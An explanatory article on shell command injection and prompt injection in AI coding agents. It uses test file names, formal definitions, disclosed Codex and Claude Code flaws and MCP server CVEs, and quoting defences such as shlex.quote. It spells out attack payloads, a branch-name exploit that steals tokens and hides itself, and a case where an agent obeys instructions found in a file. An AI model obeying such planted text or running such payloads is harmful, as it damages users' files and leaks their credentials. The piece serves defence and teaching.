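# Sanitising or rejecting outside content in shell commands built by AI agents

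## How a shell reads a command, and how a file name can change it

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. Many harnesses run shell commands that the model writes. A shell, such as bash, is a program that interprets a line of text and starts other programs, so an agent can use it to search a code base, install a package or compress a folder.

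Outside content is text that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote, whether it ends up in a command or only in the model's context (the text the model is given as input). For example, an agent that compresses a folder has to put the file names into the command, and those names may have come from an e-mail attachment or a downloaded archive. A shell treats some characters, called metacharacters, as instructions rather than text, so a semicolon in a file name can end one command and begin another. Command injection happens when outside content changes a command's structure, so that the shell does something the command's author did not intend.

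Security engineers knew about this problem long before there were AI agents. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, in which *CWE-78* covers any product that builds an operating-system command from outside input and fails to neutralise the special characters in it. GCVE's *CWE-78* page, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 9,934 vulnerabilities under this entry. MITRE's examples include a product that let remote users run commands by creating a file whose path contained metacharacters. Nearly the same thing can happen to an agent tidying a folder.

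### From a line of text to a running program

POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow, fixes the order in which a shell works. In the current edition, from The Open Group (2024), the main steps are these:

1. **Splitting into words and operators.** The shell goes through the line character by character. An unquoted space ends a word. An unquoted semicolon, vertical bar or ampersand also ends the word, and begins an operator. A quotation mark suspends these rules until its partner turns up.
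2. **Parsing.** The shell arranges the words and operators into commands according to a grammar. Commands on either side of a semicolon run one after the other; a vertical bar feeds the output of one command into the next.
3. **Expanding variables and substituted commands.** The shell replaces `$HOME` with the value of that variable, and `$(date)` with whatever the program `date` prints when the shell runs it.
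4. **Splitting the results into fields.** Where the text from step 3 did not stand in double quotes, the shell cuts it up again, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines.
5. **Expanding wildcards.** The shell replaces a pattern such as `*.pdf` with the names of the matching files.
6. **Removing quotes.** The quotation marks have done their work and the shell deletes them.
7. **Starting the program.** The shell hands the program an argument list, a series of separate strings: the program's own name first, then one string for each argument.

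Bash adds brace expansion, which it performs before the other expansions. According to *Shell Expansions*, a page of GNU's bash manual, step 6 removes only the quotation marks that were in the original line and keeps any that came from a variable, which matters for file names that contain quotation marks.

By step 7, the shell has replaced the line of text with a list of strings. If a folder holds `a.txt` and `b.txt` and someone types `gzip *.txt`, the compression program gzip receives three strings, `gzip`, `a.txt` and `b.txt`. These strings are the same whether a person typed the names or the shell filled them in. Steps 1 and 2 alone determine how many programs run and where each one's arguments stop. The shell expands words after it parses the line, immediately before it runs a command, so a semicolon that enters during step 3 or step 5 does not separate commands.

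If an unquoted semicolon is already in the line at step 1, the shell treats it as a command separator, and this is where agents get into difficulty. A harness commonly gives the shell the whole command as one string, for instance through the shell's `-c` option. That string contains both the agent's instructions and the file name it meant as data, with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. The Open Group lists the characters that a writer must always quote for the shell to take them literally: the vertical bar, ampersand, semicolon, angle brackets, parentheses, dollar sign, backquote, backslash, both kinds of quotation mark, space, tab and newline. Others, including the asterisk, question mark and hash sign, have special meaning in some positions. A file name can contain all of these characters. Wheeler (2010) explains in *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell* that the slash and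 the zero byte are the only bytes a Unix file name is certain not to contain. Wheeler (2009), in *Fixing Unix/Linux/POSIX Filenames*, argued for a ban on the worst names, but the POSIX committee has so far declined to impose one.

### Four files in a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to compress the files in a folder with gzip, which replaces each file with a smaller one ending in `.gz`. The agent lists the folder, and for each file it writes `gzip`, a space and the name exactly as listed. Four of the files serve as test cases.

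| Case | File name | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|
| A | `minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` | The name contains a second command |
| B | `Anna's notes.pdf` | Harmless, but with an apostrophe and a space |
| C | `-d` | gzip reads this as the option "decompress" |
| D | `agenda.txt` | An ordinary name; the text inside the file tells the agent to run `touch EXTRA.pdf` |

The program `touch`, which creates an empty file if none of that name exists, stands in here for a more harmful command. In MITRE's example, `;rm -rf /` takes the place of a user name, so the shell lists a directory and then deletes the file system.

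**Case A.** The agent writes `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf`. At step 1 the shell reads `gzip` up to the first space, then `minutes` up to the semicolon, which ends the word because it can begin an operator. Since `;;` is also an operator, the shell checks the next character, finds a space, and treats the semicolon as a complete operator. It then reads `touch` and `EXTRA.pdf`, which makes four words and one operator where the agent intended two words. At step 2 the grammar turns them into two commands. Steps 3 to 6 change nothing, because the line has no variables, wildcards or quotes. The shell runs `gzip` with the argument `minutes`, and `gzip` reports that no such file exists or, if one does, compresses the wrong file. The shell then runs `touch`, which creates `EXTRA.pdf` in the folder. The file the agent meant to compress is unchanged.

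The failure is also easy to miss. The shell runs the command after a semicolon whether or not the one before it succeeded, and the exit status of the whole line, a number that indicates success or failure, is that of the final command. Here the final command is `touch`, which succeeded, so a harness that checks only the exit status will record a success even though gzip's error message appears in the output.

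The same name does not cause this harm if it enters the command at a later step. If the agent had written `gzip *`, the shell would have inserted the name at step 5 as a single argument, semicolon included, and gzip would have compressed the right file. The magazine article *Filename Trouble* (2005) makes this point about wildcards in general. If the agent had put the name in a variable and written `gzip $name`, the shell would have split it at the spaces in step 4 and given gzip three arguments, `minutes;`, `touch` and `EXTRA.pdf`. That is a bug, since no file has any of those names, but the shell would have treated `touch` as an argument and run only gzip.

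**Case B.** Nobody means any harm, but the command fails. In `gzip Anna's notes.pdf` the apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, so the shell cannot finish step 1. It reports a syntax error, and nothing gets compressed. If the shell is running the command for a program rather than for a person at a keyboard, it also exits. Two such names on one line can be worse, because the apostrophes pair up. The shell splits `gzip Anna's notes.pdf Ben's notes.pdf` into the arguments `Annas notes.pdf Bens` and `notes.pdf` without a syntax error, and if a file called `notes.pdf` exists, gzip compresses it. A defence should let Anna's file through, and case B is in the set to measure how much harmless work a defence blocks.

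**Case C.** `gzip -d` contains nothing that the shell treats as special, so the shell starts gzip with one argument, `-d`, as the agent intended. But gzip reads that argument as an option. According to GNU's *Invoking gzip* (2023), `-d` means decompress, and gzip reads standard input when no file is named, so the file called `-d` is left unchanged. The wildcard that fixed case A makes case C worse. In `gzip *` the shell supplies `-d` along with all the other names, so gzip decompresses the files in the folder when the user wanted them compressed. It replaces any file ending in `.gz` with its unpacked version and skips the ordinary ones with the message "unknown suffix -- ignored", which Beard (2019) reported in *Cannot decompress file* after running `gzip -d` on a zip archive. Quotation marks do not help, since the shell deletes them at step 6, before gzip starts. Security engineers call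 this argument injection, because the value stays a single argument but the program reads it as an option. It can happen with no shell involved, as Wheeler shows with a few lines of Python.

**Case D.** The command `gzip agenda.txt` is correct and does what the user wanted. An agent doesn't need to read a file to compress it, but it may well open the file, for example to check whether it is a draft or a final version. If it does, the contents enter the model's context, including an instruction to run `touch EXTRA.pdf`. If the model follows that instruction, it writes a second valid command, and the shell runs it. This is prompt injection. It leaves the same stray file in the folder as case A, but here the shell reads both commands correctly. The error occurs earlier, when the model treats text from the file as an instruction.

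### What counts as an injection

Saying that a name "changes the structure" of a command is imprecise, and a program that checks commands needs an exact definition. Buro and Mastroeni observe in *Abstract Code Injection* that only a few papers attempt one. Su and Wassermann gave the first formal definition in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), which deals mainly with database queries but applies the same definition to shells.

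Their model is a program that joins fixed pieces of text and inputs into a command *q*. Each input may pass through a filter on the way in. A parser turns *q* into a tree, with the whole command at the root, its parts on the branches and the single tokens as leaves. The developer chooses a set *U* of grammatical categories that an input may fill, for example "a word". An input has a *valid syntactic form* if some node of the tree belongs to a category in *U* and has exactly that input as its leaves, no more and no less. Then *q* is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

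1. *q* has a valid parse tree.
2. At least one input appears in *q* without a valid syntactic form.

For case A the POSIX grammar gives this tree, leaving out some intermediate levels:

```
list
├── list
│   └── command:  gzip  minutes
├── ;
└── command:  touch  EXTRA.pdf
```

In case A, the input is everything except `gzip`, so it includes one leaf of the first command, the semicolon and the whole second command. The only node that covers all of that is the root, which also covers `gzip`. No node has exactly the input as its leaves, so case A is an injection whatever the developer puts in *U*.

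Case B is not an attack under this definition because the command does not parse, so the first condition fails. The accompanying prevention algorithm still blocks it, since it allows only commands that parse and whose inputs all have a valid form. Case C passes because `-d` is a single word where the shell's grammar allows one, and that grammar does not cover how gzip interprets the word.

Case D does not fit Su and Wassermann's model at all. They assume that the fixed pieces of a command express what the programmer intended, which is reasonable when a programmer wrote those pieces in advance. An agent's command has no fixed pieces, because the language model writes all of it after reading the outside content. In case D, the attack is in the part that should be trustworthy. If the harness treated the contents of `agenda.txt` as an input, and the language model copied `touch EXTRA.pdf` from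 it letter for letter, the copied text would fill exactly one node, a complete command. A strict *U* that allows only words would reject it, but the harness would need to know where the characters came from, and the finished string does not record that.

Su and Wassermann kept such a record in their checker, SQLCHECK, by wrapping each input in random marker strings before the application used it. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attack queries and let through all 3,824 legitimate ones, at roughly three milliseconds a query. The tests covered only database queries, and none of the attacks had been designed to beat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann give a short example for shells but no implementation.

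Ray and Ligatti argue in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that a change of syntactic structure is the wrong test for code injection, because it misses some attacks and flags some harmless queries. If a user enters `exit()` where a database query expects a PIN, the input fills exactly one node of the syntax tree, so the test allows it, even though it is a function call that may shut down the database. If a program asks for a file name *f* and an extension *e* and joins them as `'f.e'`, neither input is a complete syntactic unit, so the test flags the query even though it is harmless.

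Both counterexamples carry over to the shell. If a file is named `$(touch EXTRA.pdf)`, an agent might build the command `gzip $(touch EXTRA.pdf)`. At step 1 the shell keeps a command substitution, including its spaces, within a single word, so the file name is one word and passes any *U* that allows words. At step 3 the shell runs `touch`. The second counterexample is an agent that builds the harmless command `gzip minutes.pdf` out of `minutes` and `pdf`. Neither part is a whole word, so a *U* that allows only whole words would reject the command. A developer can fix the first problem with a finer grammar that divides words into smaller parts, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that anyone would know exactly which categories to allow.

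Their amended definition classifies injected characters by what they do. A *closed value* is a piece of a program that is fully evaluated and contains no unfilled variables, such as the number 5 or a plain string. A character counts as code if it cannot be part of any closed value. An injection occurs exactly when at least one character copied from an untrusted input is code in the finished program. The semicolon in case A and the dollar sign in `$(touch EXTRA.pdf)` are code, but the halves of `minutes.pdf` are not. For a miniature version of the database language SQL, they also prove that any application which always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its output is open to injection, because an attacker can construct an input that breaks out of whatever text surrounds it. An agent that pastes file names unchanged into commands is in the same position.

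Case C also falls outside this definition. Ray and Ligatti do not specify which parts of a shell command are closed values, but a literal word that the shell passes on unchanged is a very clear candidate, and `-d` is such a word. Case D falls outside the definition whenever the model does more than copy. If `agenda.txt` contains a request for "an empty file called EXTRA.pdf" and the model chooses `touch` itself, the only copied characters are the file name, which is a value.

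They also define a wider category, the *code-interference attack*, which occurs when a change in untrusted input alone can change the code that an application produces. Case D qualifies, because editing the text in `agenda.txt` changes the commands the agent writes. Unfortunately, much ordinary work qualifies too. Their example is a banking program that multiplies a balance by an exchange rate only if the customer picks a foreign currency. An agent that reads a project's instructions to find out how to build it also lets outside text change its commands, and users want it to. Even this wider definition doesn't cover case C, because swapping one file name for `-d` doesn't change the command's code.

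### Sanitising, rejecting and review

MITRE divides CWE-78 into two types according to what the developer meant to allow. In the first, which includes case A, the developer chooses the program and means the input to supply only an argument, as when a web page runs `nslookup` on a host name that a visitor types. In the second, the input selects the entire command, and the developer never expected an outsider to influence it. Case D resembles the second type, but with a model between the input and the command. Case C belongs to a separate class, CWE-88.

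*Sanitising* means making a value harmless in a command by quoting, escaping or deleting characters. *Rejecting* means declining to use a value or a whole source of content. *Review* means checking the finished command before it runs, either with a program or by showing it to a person.

For ordinary software, MITRE considers proper quoting and escaping the most effective protection and treats input checks as a second layer, because some values have to contain awkward characters. The subject line of an e-mail may need a semicolon, and removing it would alter the message. Su and Wassermann similarly criticise web forms that forbid the apostrophe and so reject a customer called O'Brian, whose name poses the same problem as the apostrophe in Anna's notes. MITRE's ranking depends on the developer knowing which part of the command is the value. In case D, the file name needs no quoting and gives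 no reason to reject it, so a defender has to keep the file's contents away from the model or catch `touch EXTRA.pdf` before the shell receives it.

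## How outside content gets into an agent's commands

In cases A, B and C the model copied a file name into a command, and in case D it followed an instruction inside a file. Outside content can also reach a command without passing through the model, when the harness inserts a value into a command that a developer wrote in advance. The three routes are called *pasting*, *copying* and *obeying* here:

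| Route | What happens | Who builds the string | Record of which characters came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | The harness puts a value into a fixed command | The harness, from a developer's template | Exact, until the harness joins value and template |
| Copying | The model reads a value and repeats it in a command | The model | None in the string, though the harness can compare it with what the model read |
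| Obeying | The model reads an instruction and writes a command to carry it out | The model | None, and the string may contain no outside characters at all |

The last column matters because quoting a value, or checking it against a rule, requires knowing where the value starts and ends. When code pastes a value into a command, those boundaries are clear as long as the value is still in its own variable. Su and Wassermann assume this situation, as does most traditional advice on command injection.

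### The Codex branch name

In December 2025, researchers at Phantom Labs, part of the security company BeyondTrust, reported a pasting flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that let a branch name run commands. A branch is a named line of work in a repository, which holds a project's files and their history.

A user of the cloud version of Codex chooses a repository and a branch and types a request. The web request that creates the task sends the branch name to OpenAI as a parameter, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that Codex then prepares a container (an isolated system for this one task) with the code from that branch before the agent starts running terminal commands. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* reports that Codex used the branch name without sanitising it, so bash ran any commands in the name while the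 container was cloning (downloading a copy of) the repository. The model was not involved in this step, so training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped.

The injected commands could reach the user's GitHub token because they ran during cloning, which needs it. Codex uses an OAuth token, a string that works like a temporary password, to act for the user on GitHub, and the container passed this token in plain text during cloning. Set-up also has internet access, so an injected command could send the token away. OpenAI removes the secrets that users configure before the agent starts and switches off the agent's internet access by default, but both measures take effect after set-up. In BeyondTrust's tests, the researchers got the token out through the task's output and through network requests, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft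 via command injection, report finds* (2026).

The GitHub token expired quickly, but an attacker could automate the theft and use the token before then, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. The token also had broad permissions by default, since the agent needs them to work on the user's behalf. BeyondTrust's chief security architect, Kinnaird McQuade, said the flaw gave read and write access to a victim's entire codebase.

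An attacker who could create branches in a shared repository could use the flaw against other people working there, and could make the malicious branch the default so that someone was more likely to run Codex on it. Because a long, strange branch name might have put people off, the researchers padded it with 94 ideographic spaces, a Unicode character that looks like an ordinary space, so that the Codex interface showed only `main`. They also added a piece that kept the odd characters from causing an error in bash.

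In a variant, the attacker mentioned `@codex` in a comment on a pull request (a proposed change to a repository). Codex then started a container to review the code, ran the commands in the branch name and exposed a different kind of token, the one for the Codex installation on GitHub.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025. Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* dates a first fix to 23 December and stronger shell protections to 30 January 2026. OpenAI rated the flaw "Critical Priority 1" on 5 February, after the fixes were in place. BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March.

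According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI improved its input validation and its escaping of text that goes into shell commands. It also limited what the tokens could do, how long they lasted and where the container exposed them. Validation and escaping both help prevent injection, so one may catch what the other misses. The token limits reduce what an attacker gains if an injection still succeeds.

### What git allows in a branch name

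Git, the program that manages these repositories, has rules for branch names, but a valid name is not necessarily a safe one. According to the manual for Git 2.55.0, a name cannot contain a space, tilde, caret, colon, question mark, asterisk, opening square bracket, backslash or any ASCII control character, including tab and newline. It also cannot contain certain sequences, such as two dots in a row. The rules are partly meant to help shell scripts, including those that leave a name unquoted.

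Git's naming rules keep a name from splitting at a space or expanding as a wildcard, but they allow the shell's operators. Of the fifteen characters that The Open Group says a writer must always quote, git bans only the backslash, space, tab and newline. It allows the semicolon, dollar sign, vertical bar, ampersand, backquote, parentheses, angle brackets and both kinds of quotation mark. A developer could innocently call a branch `fix;v2`, and a harness that pasted this name unquoted after `git checkout` would check out `fix` and then try to run a program called `v2`.

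Git's ban on spaces hinders an attacker, because most useful commands have arguments. BeyondTrust got around it with a shell variable that contains a space by default. The name itself has no space, but the shell inserts one when it expands the variable (step 3) and splits the text there (step 4). The ideographic spaces were also allowed, since git bans only the ASCII space.

Git handles case C better because it forbids a dash at the start of a branch name. This prevents a program from mistaking the name for an option, as long as the tool creating the branch applies git's stricter check for branches and not only its general check for references.

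### Other values that a harness or tool pastes

Three reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed in the spring of 2026. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally released the program's source code, and the company Phoenix Security searched it for places where the harness builds shell commands out of variable text. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three, each confirmed by running it:

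- **Editor.** To open a file in the user's text editor, Claude Code pasted the file's path into a command between double quotes. Double quotes hold a name with spaces together, but the shell still carries out command substitutions inside them, so a file name containing one could run a command.
- **Program lookup.** To find out whether a terminal program was installed, Claude Code pasted the value of an environment variable into a lookup command with no quotes at all. Claude Code can run on either of two JavaScript systems, and on one of them the same lookup used no shell and was safe.
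- **Login helper.** Users can store a command in the settings that fetches their login key. Claude Code ran the contents of that setting through a shell without checking them.

Phoenix Security recommended starting the programs without a shell and rejecting metacharacters in the helper settings. Anthropic closed the lookup and login-helper reports as "Informative", meaning it saw no flaw to fix. It argued that anyone who controls an environment variable, as the lookup attack requires, can already run code. It said the login helper was "working as designed" and that in non-interactive mode, whoever sets up the automation decides what to trust. The US government's National Vulnerability Database marks the login-helper entry, *CVE-2026-35022*, as disputed. VulnCheck, the company that registered the entry, rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

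Anthropic has a point about the login helper, because the setting is supposed to hold a command. It therefore resembles MITRE's second type of CWE-78, and escaping every metacharacter would break helpers that legitimately use them. The risk depends on who can write the setting. Phoenix Security describes an automated pipeline that runs Claude Code on a stranger's pull request, which includes its own settings file, in non-interactive mode, which skips the dialog asking whether to trust the folder. In that pipeline the setting is outside content, and the practical remedy is to load settings from somewhere the stranger cannot edit.

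The same defence works less well for the editor, because a file path is never supposed to contain a command. That report is also disputed. *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, lists 2.1.91 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version.

The harness ran all three commands itself, so they also bypassed the permission checks and the sandbox that Claude Code applies to the model's commands. A defence that inspects only the model's commands will miss pasting.

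Sometimes a separate program pastes outside content into the command. Many agents connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside tools. One such server, git-mcp-server, lets a model work with git repositories. The model picks an operation and fills in parameters, and the server builds the shell command. Before version 2.1.5, the server joined these parameters into a string and passed it to `child_process.exec`, which runs it in a shell.

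The advisory in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-53107* warns that prompt injection can trigger the flaw, for example when a user asks the agent to read git's logs. That attack uses two routes in sequence. The model obeys text in a log and sends a malicious parameter, which the server then pastes into a shell command. Removing the model's shell access would not have stopped this, because the server had its own. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-53107*, the fix was to switch to `execFile`, which starts git directly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) dates the advisory to 1 July 2025. Five weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025) described the same faulty call in another server, mcp-package-docs.

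### Values that the model copies

When the model writes the command without a template, the finished string does not record which part was the file name. The harness still has the directory listing, so it could search the command for names that appear there. This works if the model repeats a distinctive name exactly. But the search finds nothing if the model escapes the apostrophe in `Anna's notes.pdf`, shortens a path, or uses a wildcard. Short names cause false matches. If the folder contains a file called `test`, the search will flag every command that runs the program `test`.

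Security engineers have long used taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows the marks through a program's memory. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain that language models break this tracking because they rewrite, summarise and translate what they read. Their system, NeuroTaint, therefore compares meaning as well as wording when it looks for outside content in a tool call. This can show that a web page ended up in a report, but it is less useful for repairing a shell command, where a harness needs the exact first and last character of the value and a single misplaced quotation mark can change the result.

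### Instructions that the model obeys

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of an agent obeying instructions in outside content. A user asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub, and the description includes instructions to run a script and report the output. Codex runs the script, which sends the latest commit message to an attacker's server. The command is well formed, as in case D.

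Here the model copied the attacker's command, so a text search would find it. But outside content can also shape a command without being copied into it. If a page asks for "a clean start" and the model decides that this means deleting a folder, the command may share no words with the page. Cai and colleagues say that such attacks leave "no data footprint", which is a little too strong for their own example. In it, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its research to an attacker's address, and that address appears in both the search result and the tool call. The decision to use that tool still leaves no mark in the text.

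In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre traces the problem to the way language models predict each piece of text from all the text so far, with no separation between instructions and data. A parameterised database query has that separation because the program sends the command and the values separately, and the database never interprets a value as an instruction. The agency thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Some designs avoid the problem by keeping outside text away from the model that writes the commands.

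NeuroTaint tests whether an agent obeyed outside text by replacing the suspect text with something neutral and checking whether the agent would still have made the call. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, 92% of the links it reported between an outside source and a sensitive action were real, and it found 94% of the real links. But it works on logs after the agent has finished, so it can't stop a command. It also detects influence whether or not it is harmful, so like Ray and Ligatti's code interference it covers ordinary work too, and a person has to judge each case.

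A harness that must decide before the command runs can label the whole context instead of looking for individual characters. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a design in which each message carries a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and whatever the model writes takes on the labels of everything it was given. One untrusted file listing therefore makes every later command untrusted. The paper calls this rule sound but possibly "overly conservative", and mentions a less strict method that works out which messages influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone.

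Agent-Sentry, a system covered in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), tracks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive arguments of a tool call. Labelling each argument separately adds little precision for a shell tool, because the entire command is usually a single argument.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to what happens while a command runs. The command starts with the label of the agent's context and picks up the label of each file it reads and each server it receives data from. Its output and the files it changes get the resulting label, which Flowsh stores with the files so that it carries over to later sessions. If the final label is untrusted and the command has changed a protected file, Flowsh holds the change back until the user approves it.

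A harness can't use such a label to decide which characters to quote. But Flowsh judges a command by its effects, so it treats the stray `touch` the same way whether it came from a file's name (case A) or its contents (case D), provided that the harness labelled both as untrusted. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work, and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of terminal tasks, than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. However, the share of tasks the agent completed was 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

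## Quoting and escaping special characters automatically

When a harness pastes a value into a fixed command, it still knows which characters came from outside, so it can make them harmless before the shell reads them. It can delete the special characters, escape each one with a backslash, or put the whole value in quotation marks. The names from cases A and B come out like this, if the deleting program keeps only letters, digits, dots and hyphens:

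| Method | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | `minutestouchEXTRA.pdf` | `Annasnotes.pdf` |
| Escaping each character | `minutes\;\ touch\ EXTRA.pdf` | `Anna\'s\ notes.pdf` |
| Quoting the whole value | `'minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf'` | `'Anna'"'"'s notes.pdf'` |

Deletion stops the injection in case A, but the command now names a different file. gzip fails because `minutestouchEXTRA.pdf` does not exist, and it fails on Anna's harmless file for the same reason. A program that deletes only the semicolon leaves the spaces, so gzip receives three arguments and compresses any that exist as files.

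Removing special characters can also give different files the same name. `Anna's notes.pdf` and `Annas notes.pdf` both become `Annasnotes.pdf`, and if a third file already has that name, gzip compresses that one instead. An attacker can exploit this by naming a file `budget;.xlsx`. If a user downloads it and asks an agent to delete it, removing the semicolon makes the command delete `budget.xlsx`, which may be the user's own file. No injection takes place, since the shell parses the command correctly.

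Escaping with backslashes preserves every character in a file name except a newline. According to The Open Group, a shell treats a backslash followed by a newline as a line continuation and removes both characters. File names can contain newlines, so if an escaper puts a backslash before one, the shell will drop it from the name.

An escaper also needs a rule for which characters get a backslash. The Open Group warns that future editions of the standard may make some characters special in more situations, so it is safer to leave a short list of harmless characters alone and escape the rest. MITRE recommends this too, but adds that if a value still needs white space, the developer should wrap it in quotes after escaping. In a POSIX shell, a program should either escape or quote a value, because doing both can leave unwanted backslashes in it. Single quotes make a backslash an ordinary character,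 and double quotes leave it special only before a few characters, which do not include the semicolon. For example, `"minutes\; touch EXTRA.pdf"` names a file with a backslash in it.

### The algorithm in Python's `shlex.quote`

Python's standard library has a function for quoting a value, `shlex.quote`. Its present design goes back to a patch by Brandl (2010), who considered backslashes but found the results less readable. The code, which a bug report on Launchpad reproduces, works as follows:

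1. If the value is empty, return a pair of single quotes, `''`.
2. If every character is an unaccented letter, a digit, an underscore or one of `@ % + = : , . / -`, return the value unchanged.
3. Otherwise, replace each apostrophe in the value with the five characters `'"'"'` and put single quotes around the result.

Step 1 is needed because the shell would drop an unquoted empty value from the argument list. This matters for values such as commit messages, which can be empty, unlike file names.

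In case A, the file name contains a semicolon and spaces, which are outside the safe set, but no apostrophe, so the function only adds the outer quotes. The command becomes `gzip 'minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf'`. The shell treats the semicolon as part of a word and starts gzip with the correct file name as its only argument.

Anna's file takes a little more work, because the apostrophe in the name would close the quotation. The function's output consists of three pieces with no space between them:

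```
'Anna'   "'"   's notes.pdf'
```

The first and third pieces are in single quotes, and the second is an apostrophe in double quotes. Because there are no spaces between the pieces, the shell treats them as one word, removes the quotation marks and passes `Anna's notes.pdf` to gzip.

The same reasoning works for every value. Split a value at its apostrophes into pieces *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, none of which contains an apostrophe. Step 3 then produces

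```
'p₀' "'" 'p₁' "'" … "'" 'pₙ'
```

without the spaces. Under the Open Group's rules:

- Single quotes preserve every character between them, and only another single quote can end them. No piece contains one, so each quotation ends exactly where the function closed it.
- Inside double quotes the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash can keep a special meaning, but an apostrophe cannot.
- The end of a quotation does not end a word, so all the pieces form a single word.
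- No dollar sign or backquote is active, so the shell has nothing to expand. It also does not split quoted text or treat it as a wildcard.

Removing the added quotation marks restores the original value exactly, including newlines, which defeat the backslash method, and command substitutions such as `$(touch EXTRA.pdf)`. The only byte quoting cannot handle is the zero byte, which no file name or argument can contain. The malicious branch name in the Codex attack contained a dollar sign, so `shlex.quote` would have put the whole name in single quotes, and git would have received it as a single unusual name.

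### The case for quoting

Unlike deleting characters or rejecting values, quoting preserves all legitimate input. Anna's file and the hostile name both reach gzip intact. The developer also does not have to anticipate attacks, as they would when writing a list of forbidden patterns, which can omit a dangerous one. The argument above covers every value.

MITRE ranks quoting and escaping above input checks. It expects that proper quoting will probably still prevent an injection even if a developer forgets to check one of a hundred input fields.

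Plenty of agent software still omits this step. A December 2025 vulnerability report in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes HexStrike AI, a tool server that connects to agents through MCP. The server did not sanitise arguments by default, so if an argument began with a semicolon, it ran the rest as a command, typically as root, the account with full control of the machine. Quoting would have stopped this, at least for any field meant to hold a single argument.

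Even supporters of quoting do not always recommend it first. Python's *shlex* documentation describes `quote` as being for cases "where you cannot use a list", and MITRE likewise advises developers to replace calls that take one command string with calls that take separate arguments. Quoting is mainly for commands that need a shell, such as those containing a pipe.

### Where correct quoting fails

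The proof assumes that the value starts outside any other quotes, that exactly one shell parses it, and that this shell follows the POSIX rules. A harness can break any of these assumptions even if its quoting function is correct.

**The template already has quotes.** Many developers write `gzip '{name}'`, with quotes around the placeholder, because they know that names can contain spaces. If the program also quotes the value, case A becomes

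```
gzip ''minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf''
```

The two layers of quoting cancel each other out. The first two apostrophes now form an empty quotation, so `minutes` is unquoted and the semicolon separates two commands again.

With double quotes in the template, the semicolon in case A is harmless, but gzip looks for a file whose name begins and ends with an apostrophe. A file called `$(touch EXTRA.pdf)` is worse, because single quotes have no effect inside double quotes and the shell runs `touch` when it processes `gzip "'$(touch EXTRA.pdf)'"`. Tests with ordinary names will not reveal either mistake, because `shlex.quote` returns `agenda.txt` unchanged and the command works.

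**A second shell reads the text.** Suppose the folder is on another computer and the agent uses ssh, a program for running commands remotely:

```
ssh home gzip 'minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf'
```

The local shell reads the line correctly and removes the quotes. ssh then joins its arguments with spaces and sends them to a shell on the other computer. That shell receives `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` and runs both commands. The same happens with `bash -c`, which starts a second shell on the same machine.

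The remedy, which Python demonstrates with an ssh command, is to quote once for each shell, starting with the innermost. The program first quotes the file name and builds the gzip command, then quotes that entire command as a single value for the local shell:

```
ssh home 'gzip '"'"'minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf'"'"''
```

This is correct but hard to read, and it gets harder with each round of quoting, which turns *n* apostrophes into 3*n* + 2. The one in Anna's file name becomes five after one round and seventeen after two. The developer also has to know how many shells there are, because injection is possible again with one round too few, and the program receives quotation marks as part of the name with one too many.

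**Quoting designed for one shell can fail in another.** In *PEP 787*, a proposal for changing Python's standard library, Humrich and Coghlan (2025) ran the same short program with `shlex.quote` on two systems. In a POSIX shell, the value `; pwd` came out as plain text, but in `cmd.exe`, the traditional Windows shell, a value with an apostrophe and an ampersand ran a second command. `cmd.exe` does not treat single quotes as quotation marks, so even a harmless filename such as `R&D budget.xlsx` can split a command in two.

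Quoting functions meant for Windows can also fail. The video downloader yt-dlp lets users run a command after each download, with details such as the video's title inserted into it. It used its own conversion to quote these details. According to a September 2023 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the conversion failed to escape some special characters for `cmd.exe`, so whoever controlled a video's details could run code on the user's computer. Some values cannot be quoted safely on Windows, so a program can only reject them.

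The operating system does not reliably determine which quoting rules apply. Dower and Askar, in *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS*, point out that bash is easy to get on Windows and that Linux has shells that do not follow POSIX. Dower also believes that PowerShell, a Microsoft shell, uses its own quoting rules on Linux. A harness that runs on its users' machines therefore has to check which shell will receive the command, or always start the same one.

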